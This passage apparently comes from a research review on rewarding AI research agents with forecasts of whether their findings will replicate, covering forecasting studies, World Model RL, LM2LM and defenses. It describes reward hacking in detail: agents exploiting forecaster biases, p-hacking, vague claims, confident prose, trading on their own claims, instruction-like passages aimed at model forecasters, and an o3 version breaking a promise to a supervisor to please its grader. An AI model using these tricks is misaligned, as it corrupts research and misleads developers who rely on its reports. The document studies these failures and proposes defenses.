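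Vivalt carefully checked whether the models could have seen the answers. The papers came out after each model's training data ended, and the models had no web access. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the papers in the study but recognized some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their results had been disclosed earlier, so this check seems to work.

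The models' uncertainty estimates in this study were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the real effects fell inside the 80% intervals, and errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider. But Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. An AI agent's plans would probably need to be just as specific for the forecasts to work as well.

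The results in the natural sciences were much worse. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14–26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 10–13% overall. The questions are based on papers from after March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues say was later than the models' training data. The models could not search the web.

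The models were also no more accurate when they were confident, getting about 20% of answers right either way. Human experts were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment. A forecaster whose confidence doesn't track its accuracy is a poor source of rewards, because the reward is its stated confidence.

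This may be out of date, because the newest models that Sehwag and colleagues tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) are well behind the current frontier. Newer models could explain the contrast with Vivalt's results, but trials in economics may also be easier to predict than experiments in chemistry, and the two studies asked about uncertainty in different ways.

### The missing test

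Frontier models are arguably already better forecasters than SCORE's machine systems. An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. If we counted each of Bansal and colleagues' outcomes only as above or below the median, and forecasts and outcomes followed a bell curve, the correlation would be about 0.56, compared with an estimated 0.45 for SCORE's human forecasters. Chakravorti and colleagues also cite recent work in which groups of language models matched or approached the accuracy of human forecasting crowds.

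But these figures describe different tasks. Bansal and colleagues counted every idea, including the ones that failed. An agent would report mainly the ideas that seemed to work, and the forecaster would have to separate real improvements from lucky ones. Many of the changes in their data were close to zero, where luck matters most and the models were least accurate. Skill at choosing between untested ideas may therefore be a poor guide to skill at judging results an agent has already selected. The drop in the third round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge suggests that skill can fail to transfer even between collections of human research.

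Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which is to forecast whether AI-written papers will replicate and then try to replicate them. Luo and colleagues came closest, but they checked whether an auditor could find known flaws, not whether the claims held up on new data. AI systems also can't yet be relied on to determine whether a paper replicates. Falck and colleagues warn that a failed replication by their agent, Faraday, doesn't suggest a fundamental problem with the original research.

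The test would need little computing for small machine-learning experiments. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, so running all 269 ideas five more times, with new random settings and new test data, would take at most about 340 hours. An agent could write up the ideas that had seemed to work the first time. Some forecasters would then see only the paper, and others would also see the plan, code and logs. With 100 claims, half of which replicated, a measured AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.80. That would be precise enough to show whether the forecasts were better than guessing, but probably not to show which of two good forecasters was better.

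## Research agents trained on predicted results

No published training run appears to have rewarded a research agent with forecasts of replicability. The closest work rewards an agent with the predicted result of an experiment, such as the score a program would get if someone ran it. This work still helps test whether forecasts stay accurate when developers train an agent against them, because researchers can run some of the experiments and compare the results with the predictions.

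Other training runs use rewards that are less like forecasts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learned to write research plans from an automatic grader's scores, without anyone carrying out the plans. Falck and colleagues also used an automatic judge to train Faraday, their agent for replicating papers. They hid the rubric from the agent, and the judge could inspect and rerun the agent's code. In cases where the judge preferred Faraday's work to that of two frontier models, human experts did too, which suggests that the judge's scores still reflected the quality of the work after training. But the judge graded finished work and didn't predict whether a claim would hold up on new data.

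Developers can also train the forecaster instead of the researcher. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Early attempts led to reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing the task properly, so the researchers had to train the model on examples of good reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

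### Training against a learned reward

Researchers have studied overoptimization mostly in language models that answer users' questions. Having people rate every answer would be slow, so developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system trains against such a model. They used a fixed model in place of human raters and treated its ratings as the true reward. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true reward rose at first but fell once the system had moved too far from its original behavior.

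Aouad and colleagues asked how much this depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. In a simplified setting, they prove a limit on how much the true reward can improve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible answers, and K measures how far training has moved the system from its original behavior. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more training can't raise the limit and may make the system worse.

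More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows a gain only 37% larger. The best results in their experiments followed a curve of the same shape. However, the proof applies only to comparisons chosen in advance. Data about the system's current answers could be more useful.

The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case where changing the prompt raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had copied the expected wording,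 and the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

Training on an imperfect reward can also work well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the imperfect reward's errors favor the behavior that training encourages. We therefore can't tell from results in legal writing what would happen to a research agent.

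### World Model RL

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Each agent writes a program that trains a model and makes predictions. Its score is the percentile that those predictions would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. Generating many programs at once takes fairly little computing power, but each one needs its own graphics processor (GPU) for up to 20 minutes when it runs.

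Their method, World Model RL, uses a language model to read the program and predict its score. This "world model" is the same model that the agent started from, and it doesn't change during training. Yang and colleagues divide its error into two parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The noise varies from one prediction to the next and averages zero. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging many of the world model's predictions of the same program's score.

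Suppose an agent can solve a task by method A, which has a real score of 0.60, or method B, which has a real score of 0.50. On average, the world model predicts 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B. Method B will usually get positive credit, so training makes the agent use it more often. The average predicted score approaches 0.65 while the real score falls to 0.50. More training won't correct this, because the bias always pushes the agent in the same direction. If the predictions were only noisy, the errors would push in different directions and mostly cancel.

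Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. After T training steps, the expected gap between the agent's true score and the best achievable score is at most

(1 − γμ/4)^T × Δ₀ + C₁B² + C₂γV

Δ₀ is the gap before training, γ is the size of each training step, B is the largest bias on any attempt, and V is the variance of the updates, including the effect of the noise. The other symbols are constants that describe the training problem. The first term shrinks as training continues, and smaller steps shrink the last term. But the bias term contains neither T nor γ, so longer training and smaller steps don't reduce it.

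This is a worst-case limit, so an agent may do much better. The proof also assumes that training on real scores wouldn't get stuck at a poor solution, which may not be true for a large language model.

To reduce both kinds of error, World Model RL runs a small share of the programs:

1. In each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at each of eight tasks. The world model predicts a score for every attempt.
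2. The system also runs all eight programs for at least one of the tasks. Across training, it does this for about 10% of the groups of attempts.
3. Once it has 200 pairs of predicted and real scores, the system fits a curve that converts predictions into real scores as accurately as possible. The curve may never slope downward. The system refits it after every 64 new pairs.
4. The system converts the predictions with this curve before it calculates credits.
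5. It combines the updates from all the groups, giving more weight to those with real scores. This weight increases when the converted predictions become less accurate.

The curve can correct predictions that are generally too high or too low, but it can't reverse the order of two predictions. If the real results in the earlier example included equal numbers of A and B, the best curve would convert both predictions to 0.55. The agent would stop learning to prefer B, but it could learn to prefer A only from the groups with real scores.

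Yang and colleagues prove that these corrections shrink the bias term toward zero, but they assume that the bias depends only on a program's true score and never ranks a worse program above a better one. This assumption would fail if an agent found a kind of program that the world model overrates.

Giving real scores extra weight offers some protection against poor predictions. A group with real scores starts at about twice the weight of a predicted group and can rise to four times. At that maximum, one real group alongside seven predicted ones would account for 4/11, or 36%, of the update. The paper describes the method as falling back toward ordinary training when predictions are poor, but in this case most of the update would still come from predictions.

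The corrections worked well in practice. The table shows the agents' average leaderboard percentiles on competitions they had not trained on, from two collections called MLE-Dojo and DSBench. The agents had 4 billion or 9 billion parameters.

| Agent and reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B, real scores | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
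| 4B, corrected predictions | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, before training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 9B, real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9B, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, corrected predictions | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on corrected predictions took less than a third of the computing time of training on real scores for the 9B agent, and just under a third for the 4B agent. Uncorrected predictions still gave between 56% and 71% of the improvement from real scores, so there was no sign of collapse.

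Corrected predictions did better than real scores, which is surprising. Predictions may sometimes be less noisy than the result of a single run, or the difference may partly be luck. I am more confident that the two rewards were about equally good than that the predictions were better.

Simply mixing real scores with uncorrected predictions worked worse than using real scores alone. Adding the curve improved results by 2.2 to 2.8 points, and adding only the extra weight on real scores improved them by 0.9 to 1.7. A modest amount of real data therefore helped, but the benefit depended on how the system used it.

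These competitions are public, and models may have read about the winning solutions. Predicting the results of new research could be harder.

### LM2LM

Running 10% of the experiments would still be expensive if each one required training a language model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method called LM2LM for this kind of research. Their agent proposes changes to how a small language model is built or trained, such as a different learning rate. A separate AI system turns the proposal into code.

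Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical training run for the agent might have 100 updates, each using 32 research situations with eight proposals per situation, for a total of 25,600 proposals. Testing each proposal with a 45-GPU-hour run would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

Lin and colleagues therefore have GPT-6 Sol predict the results. They put records of real experiments in its prompt, starting with 100, but don't retrain it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such records and found that they raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.51 to 0.77.

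The reward is based on the predicted gain, which is how much the proposal would reduce the language model's error compared with a standard version. The system divides this by the typical size of gains on that task, so that tasks with large gains don't dominate training, and limits the result to between −6 and 6. For example, if the predicted gain is 0.010 and the typical size is 0.004, the reward is 2.5. Proposals get a small bonus for differing from others in their group. Repeated proposals rank below all valid new ones, and proposals that can't be turned into code get −6.

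After 16, 40 and 64 training steps, Lin and colleagues ran some of the current agent's proposals and added the results to the predictor's records. They chose proposals with high predicted gains, because training was about to make the agent produce more of these. By step 96, the agent had made about 24,600 proposals, and the team had run 100 of them, or 0.4%.

The researchers then tested the agent by running four of its proposals in each of 60 new research situations. They measured gains in thousandths of a bit per byte, a unit for how well a model predicts text. The untrained agent's proposals made the model worse by 7.94 on average, while the trained agent's improved it by 17.06. The share of proposals that made the model worse fell from 70.4% to 39.2%. Results also improved for diffusion language models, which generate text differently.

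When asked to propose changes after seeing 300 real experiments, GPT-6 Sol achieved an average gain of 6.15. The trained agent's average was higher, but it beat GPT-6 Sol in only 51.7% of the research situations. Much of its lead came from the Qwen3 family of models, where its average gain was 67.58. Without that family, its average was 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. The agent learned something useful, but its advantage over a stronger model may be small for most model families.

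### When the predictor became worse than guessing

Lin and colleagues also trained an agent with a predictor that kept its original 100 records. They ran proposals from both agents at several points in training and checked how often each predictor had correctly identified the better of two proposals.

The predictor with fixed records was right 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% of the time at step 128, which is worse than chance. The predictor that received new results was still right 61% of the time at step 128. This is the clearest measured case of overoptimization in a research agent.

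At step 16, 18% of the proposals that received positive credit from the fixed predictor were actually worse than their group's average. This share rose to 46% by step 64 and 55% by step 128, when training was encouraging below-average proposals more often than above-average ones. With updated records, the share was between 30% and 36% at all three steps.

Accuracy may have fallen because the agent had moved on to proposals that the old records didn't cover. To test this, Lin and colleagues took the proposals from the agent trained with updated records and scored them using only the original records. Accuracy at step 128 was 44%, compared with 61% using the updated records, so unfamiliar proposals seem to explain much of the decline. The further drop to 37% for the agent trained with the original records suggests that it had also learned to favor proposals that its predictor overrated, although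 the seven-point difference could partly be chance.

One example is a change to how much text models in the NanoChat family processed before each parameter update. None of the original records covered this change. The predictor gave it a reward of between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that used it rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. Training reinforces whatever gets a high reward, so this could happen without the agent knowing that the predictor was wrong.

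With updated records, the first round of real experiments included seven proposals that used the change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then lowered the reward for the change to −1.66, and the share of proposals using it fell to 8% by step 64. A correction curve like the one in World Model RL would probably have handled this error poorly. Because the curve depends only on the predicted score, it would have lowered the reward for every proposal with a similar prediction, including good ones.

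The choice of experiments also mattered. These are the average gains for three agents whose predictors had each received the results of 100 additional experiments by step 96:

| Additional experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The agent's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| Proposals prepared before training | 14.76 |
| A random sample of the agent's proposals | 10.84 |

All three agents did much better than the untrained one. The order of the last two is unexpected, because results from the agent's own proposals should be more relevant than results from proposals prepared beforehand. Training runs vary, so the order might change if someone repeated the comparison.

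Lin and colleagues found two problems with the random sample. Its first round didn't include the harmful NanoChat change, so the predictor kept rewarding that change until the second round, after step 40. The agent took time to adjust, and the change reached 80% of NanoChat proposals at step 48 before its share fell. The sample also included a change to another model family, OLMo, that happened to work well on the one task where the team tried it. The predictor generalized too much from this real result and began to reward the change, which eventually made up 53% of the agent's proposals for new OLMo tasks and made those models worse on average.

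### Reward models for research ideas

Some researchers have tried to score ideas without using experimental results. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from ideas extracted from machine-learning papers. In one part, an evaluator must choose between an idea from a paper accepted at a major conference and one from a rejected paper. In another, it must identify which of two similar papers was cited at a much higher rate.

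Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing evaluators, including general language models and systems designed to review research. The highest accuracy was 62.8% on conference decisions and 60.6% on citations. Guessing would give 50%. They then trained their own reward model on 19,670 pairs of ideas, and it reached 67.8% on conference decisions and 72.4% on citations.

This is a weaker signal than a predicted experimental result, even when the predictions are accurate. Reviewers and citing authors may favor fashionable ideas, and neither acceptance nor citations show that a result would hold up. The test also leaves out close cases, such as papers whose review scores differ by less than half a point, and an agent's eight attempts at one question could easily be closer than that.

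Xin and colleagues used their model to choose among finished ideas, not to train an agent. This is safer because no agent is adapting to the model's mistakes, but choosing the best of many ideas can still favor overrated ones. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, likewise used predictions only to choose which experiments to run, and found rankings more reliable than predictions of exact scores.

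### The longer wait for replications

World Model RL and LM2LM both depend on getting real results quickly. A program in World Model RL runs for at most 20 minutes. LM2LM's 200 real experiments ran for about 340 hours in total, or less than two hours each on average. But a replication in the social sciences takes about a year. If developers copied LM2LM's three rounds of corrections, they would wait about three years for replications.

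Developers could keep training the agent while they waited for replications, but LM2LM's fixed predictor shows why this is risky. The predictor was useful at step 16, but by step 64 almost half of the proposals it encouraged were below average. Developers could instead stop after a few steps and continue only once the replications were done. That would limit the damage from a bad forecast, but it would also limit how much the agent could learn each year.

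Replication also provides far fewer results to learn from. World Model RL collects 200 pairs of predicted and real scores before it first corrects the predictions, while SCORE completed replications for only 164 papers. Wang and colleagues had 2,653 records of machine-learning experiments. Chakravorti and colleagues trained their replication forecaster on 402 outcomes, only 89 of them from SCORE.

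Each replication result also contains less information than an experiment in LM2LM, which shows how much a change helped or hurt. A replication scored by the usual criterion only succeeds or fails, and a real effect can fail to replicate by chance. A forecaster that changed its predictions for a whole type of study after one such failure could repeat the mistake that LM2LM's predictor made with OLMo.

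Developers can replicate small machine-learning experiments within hours. For claims about such experiments, they could train one agent on forecasts of whether its claims would replicate and another on real replications, then compare how many of each agent's new claims replicated. This would test the proposal directly, although success wouldn't show that it works in fields where replications take a year.

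## How an agent could learn to exploit the forecasters

Training can teach an agent to exploit a forecaster's errors, even tiny ones, without the agent planning to do so. LM2LM's agent, for example, learned to favor a harmful change that its predictor overrated.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, all equally likely to replicate. Four of the write-ups happen to describe the procedure in more detail, and the forecaster gives those four a 0.62 chance of replicating and the others 0.60. The detailed write-ups each get a credit of +0.01 and the others −0.01. These credits are small, but they reward detail in every group, while the effects of accidental differences mostly cancel. Over thousands of groups, the agent would learn to add the extra detail to almost every paper. The usual version of group-relative training also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's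 scores, which would turn +0.01 into +1 here.

### Five ways to raise a forecast

The simplest way for an agent to get a high forecast is to report something safe or already known, such as that people remember a larger share of a short list than of a long one. If it reported only claims that forecasters rightly gave a 0.95 chance of replicating, their Brier score would be about 0.05. That score is excellent, so developers who tracked nothing else would think training was going well. A narrower assignment gives the agent less room to do this.

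An agent can also raise its forecast by analyzing the same data in several ways and reporting the result with the smallest p-value. Suppose an agent tests whether background music affects concentration, and the music has no effect. The agent has four measures of concentration and two reasonable rules for excluding participants, which makes eight possible analyses. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Attempts that include more analyses would tend to get higher forecasts, so training would make them more common.

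An agent can also make weak work read like strong work. It might run a survey with a poor measure of loneliness, then describe it in the detailed, confident style that Herzenstein and colleagues found in replicable studies. This would raise the forecast without making the claim more likely to replicate.

Attentive readers can still be too trusting. In Wang and colleagues' study of 405 online workers, 92% of the answers gave the correct number of participants in the experiment, so most workers were clearly reading the material. As a group, they were still too optimistic, and their forecasts had no significant rank correlation with the real outcomes. They didn't see the results sections, which might have helped them.

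If an agent can communicate with its forecasters, it may learn to influence them directly. It could answer their questions persuasively or, if it had a trading account, buy shares in its own claim. A language model forecaster might follow a passage in the paper as an instruction instead of weighing it as evidence. An agent could produce such a passage by accident, and the high reward would make similar passages more likely.

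The wording of a claim can make a later test hard to fail. Suppose an agent claims that a reminder letter changes how many people pay their taxes in at least one of ten regions. Even if the letter does nothing anywhere, a replication that tests each region separately has a 40% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one. The chance would be only 5% for a claim about one named region, or 2.5% if the claim also gave the direction of the effect. A good forecaster would therefore give the vaguer claim a higher chance of replicating, and the agent would earn more for it.

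Forecasts for safe or vaguely worded claims can be accurate, so real replications would not reveal either problem, though they could reveal the other three.

### How much exploitation it takes

The following calculation is this reference's own and uses no experimental data. Call a claim sound if it would replicate and unsound otherwise. Suppose the forecaster's scores for sound and unsound claims follow bell curves with the same spread. An AUC of 0.76, the median for SCORE's human forecasters, then means that the average scores for the two groups are one standard deviation apart. Suppose also that half of all claims are sound, and that developers accept every claim that scores above the midpoint between the two averages.

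| | Sound claims that pass | Unsound claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploitation | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Better presentation of unsound claims | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Best of five unsound attempts | 69% | 84% | 45% |

In the second row, better presentation raises the scores of unsound claims by one standard deviation. The two curves now coincide, so the forecast can't distinguish sound claims from unsound ones. This assumes that better presentation doesn't raise the scores of sound claims, perhaps because their write-ups already look good. If it raised them just as much, the ranking would not change and developers would only need to raise the threshold.

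In the last row, the agent makes five independent unsound attempts and submits the one with the highest score. Each attempt has a 69% chance of scoring below the threshold, so all five do about 16% of the time (0.69⁵), and the submitted attempt passes the other 84%. If each sound claim gets only one attempt, the AUC falls to about 0.45, and rewards based on these scores would slightly favor the unsound claims.

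### Causes of replicability and signs of it

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

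Their model is a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant may then change some features, which subtracts from its payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if it subtracts less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

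One solution is to raise the standard to allow for gaming. Suppose a used book costs $5 and parents would pay up to $250 to get their child admitted. They could add about 50 books, so a school that wants children from homes that already had 100 books should require about 150. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding nearly optimal rules when costs have a structure like this one. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

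This defense depends on features being hard to change, but a research agent can rewrite a paper with almost no effort. The agent could meet any standard for style that the developers set, even if its claims were unsound. By contrast, recruiting more participants always costs money.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what a response to the rule causes. Their example is a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If better engineers simply tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without becoming any better at the job. They define the improvement from a rule f as

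I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

Here Y is the outcome the organization cares about, and people improve on average if I(f) is positive. For a research agent, Y could be whether a claim replicates.

Rewarding larger samples should give a positive value. Suppose one in ten of an agent's hypotheses is a real effect with a correlation of 0.10, and the rest are false. With 206 participants, about 30% of the real effects and 5% of the false ones reach statistical significance, so about 40% of the significant findings are real. With 545 participants, 64% of the real effects reach significance, and the share of significant findings that are real rises to 59%. Rewarding a confident style does not change that share.

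The cues from earlier studies can be sorted in the same way:

| Cue | Relation to replication | What a reward for it could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sample | Cause | Recruiting more participants |
| Small p-value | Sign that depends on how the agent obtained it | Larger samples or repeated analyses |
| Simple effect, not an interaction | Depends on the choice of question | Asking simpler questions |
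| Plausible finding | Depends on the choice of question | Reporting what people already believe |
| Detailed, confident prose | Sign | Rewriting the paper |
| Short paper | Sign | Cutting the paper |

Developers can keep some cues that are only signs. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on a sign can lead to improvement if changing the cause and the sign together is easier than changing the sign alone. A small p-value could be such a cue. If the agent can repeat analyses without effort or detection, a reward for small p-values encourages repetition. If developers count every analysis and adjust for the total, recruiting more participants may become the easiest way to get a small p-value.

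Sorting the cues correctly is hard, though. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships among the features. SCORE's data can show which features correlate with replication, but not what would happen if an agent changed one of them. Developers could test this by randomly assigning different sample sizes or writing styles to an agent's studies and then trying to replicate the results.

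### Would other traders correct the price?

Prediction markets have some protection against manipulation, because anyone who notices a wrong price can profit by correcting it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes two earlier laboratory experiments in which this protection seemed to work. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders extra for a higher median price. The other traders knew that these traders would push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In an experiment by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators earned a bonus for misleading observers who were using the market to make predictions, but the observers' predictions were no less accurate.

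*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average when other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. Manipulation increases the profit from being well informed, so more traders gather information.

Manipulators in the laboratory experiments still lost money on bad trades, which limited how hard they pushed the price. Deck and colleagues removed this limit by paying manipulators only for how wrong the forecasters' investments were. In each affected round, one manipulator knew the true answer and had a third of the market's money. Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 or 0.59 with the best estimate from all the traders' information, depending on how much cash the traders had. The correlation fell to 0.02 with manipulators.

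Each condition had only one session with eight ordinary traders, so part of the difference may come from who took part. Deck and colleagues also found that the market still held some information, in offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted.

An agent that could trade would resemble these manipulators, because its reward would be the price, not its trading profit. But everyone would know that it would benefit from a higher price, as in the 2006 experiment.

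A field experiment suggests that even small trades can have lasting effects on prices. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) bet in a random subset of 817 markets on the platform Manifold, moving each price up or down by five percentage points. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another platform offered a forecast of the same event. A new claim from a research agent would probably have few traders and no outside forecast.

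Corrections also depend on traders expecting a payment. In the automated market described earlier, with b at 100, suppose a manipulator pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.80 when the true probability is 0.50. The manipulator can expect to lose about 22 tokens, and a trader who pushes the price back can expect to gain the same amount. But if the organizers test only one claim in 24, about the share in SCORE, and refund all trades on the others, the expected loss and gain both fall below one token. That makes manipulation very cheap and leaves traders little reason to correct it.

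*Replication Markets* also warns that if organizers use prices to decide which claims to replicate, traders may move prices to get tests of the claims they expect to profit from. It proposes decision markets, in which organizers choose claims partly at random. Organizers can then restore the expected profit from correcting a price by paying more on claims that were unlikely to be chosen, though most traders would still earn nothing on most claims.

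Keeping the agent out of the market would be simpler. The agent could still mislead traders with its paper, but it could not move the price by trading. It would also help if people knew that the market was protected. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers relied too little on market prices when they merely suspected manipulation. Developers with similar suspicions might give good forecasts too little weight.

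### Changing what the forecaster sees

Developers can reduce the effect of presentation by rewriting every paper in the same plain style. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIGER*, where they trained agents to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. For each researcher, they trained a reward model on ratings of 2,000 ideas. Before this model scores a new idea, a separate language model rewrites the idea to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty without changing the scientific content. Another model reads the original version and subtracts points for problems such as misrepresenting earlier work, repackaging known ideas or proposing a study that can't be done.

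One experiment measured the benefit of each part of an agent by training versions with a part missing. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took the role of the researcher and chose between ideas for 76 requests. It preferred the full system's ideas to those from the version without rewriting 45 times, which could easily be chance. It chose them over ideas from the version without quality checks 69 times, so those checks were clearly useful.

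Neutral rewriting would remove the advantage in the second row of the worked example if all of it came from wording. It would not help with the last row, where the reported result is the best of five, or with an invented procedure, because it changes only the wording. Gu and colleagues say that researchers still need to examine how well rewriting preserves the content. Rewriting could also remove honest signs of doubt, but that may do little harm, since a paper's wording added little to the forecasts in Herzenstein and colleagues' data. I expect rewriting to be worth the small extra effort for replicability forecasts, although TIGER tested only taste.

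Hiding the forecaster's workings from the agent is less promising because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions. A research agent would receive thousands of scores during training, and the training algorithm would use each one to adjust the agent toward higher scores.

Using several forecasters helps if they make different mistakes. If confident prose raises one forecaster's score by one standard deviation and has no effect on four others, the average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations. But if all five were trained on the same human papers, confident prose may raise all their scores. A 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Gu and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Developers could also keep one forecaster out of training and use it only for comparison. If the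 training forecaster's scores rose while the other's stayed flat, the agent would probably be exploiting a flaw in the training forecaster.

Full logs deal with repeated attempts more directly. Suppose the developers in the worked example know from the logs that the agent made five independent attempts at every claim, sound or unsound, and submitted the best. They can raise the threshold by 1.16 standard deviations, the average amount by which the best of five scores exceeds a single score. About 77% of sound claims would then pass, compared with 22% of unsound ones. This separates the two groups better than before the agent started selecting, because the best of five scores varies less than a single score. The result requires the forecaster's errors to be independent across attempts.

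Developers can also require preregistration, where the agent records its hypothesis and analysis before it collects data. Someone else could write the replication test at the same stage, including exactly what would count as failure. This would prevent the agent from testing ten regions and then claiming an effect in whichever one happened to show it. Every registered study would need a score, including those that found nothing. Otherwise, the agent could register many studies and submit only the best.

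An agent might still run analyses that it doesn't disclose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how the chance of detection can change such behavior. In its example, an applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, plus another 2 if detected. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant misreports. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

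Suppose a research agent's undisclosed analyses raise the forecast by 0.3 and the penalty for being caught is 1. The developers would need to detect more than 30% of cases to make honesty the better choice. That seems achievable if the computing system records everything automatically. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also caution that more checking isn't always better, because honest people are sometimes wrongly accused. An agent that often lost reward for honest work might learn to avoid complicated analyses.

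### Agents that learn what their grader wants

So far, the agent has discovered each trick by trial and error. Some models also seem to learn a more general habit of doing whatever they believe will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking.

To measure which party a model tries to please, the researchers further trained two copies of it on invented documents. One copy read that its grader preferred a certain coding style while users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its own grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The documents set the two preferences in conflict because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants. The researchers checked the method on models they had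 deliberately trained to please one party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everyone.

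In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training a different model to cheat on programming tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

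*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the same researchers' summary of the work, gives a simple example. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A research agent with this habit might not need thousands of attempts to discover that forecasters favor confident prose, since it could have read that they do. It could also adapt quickly if developers replaced one forecaster with another. Penalizing a particular trick might only teach the agent what the new grader rewards. Whenever the forecasts are right, an agent aiming for high forecasts produces the same claims as one aiming for true findings, so the reward can't distinguish them.

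These results come from coding tasks and models without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. Nobody appears to have run the test on a research agent. Developers could run it by training one copy of the agent on documents in which forecasters reward bold wording and the developers want caution, and another copy on documents in which those preferences are swapped.

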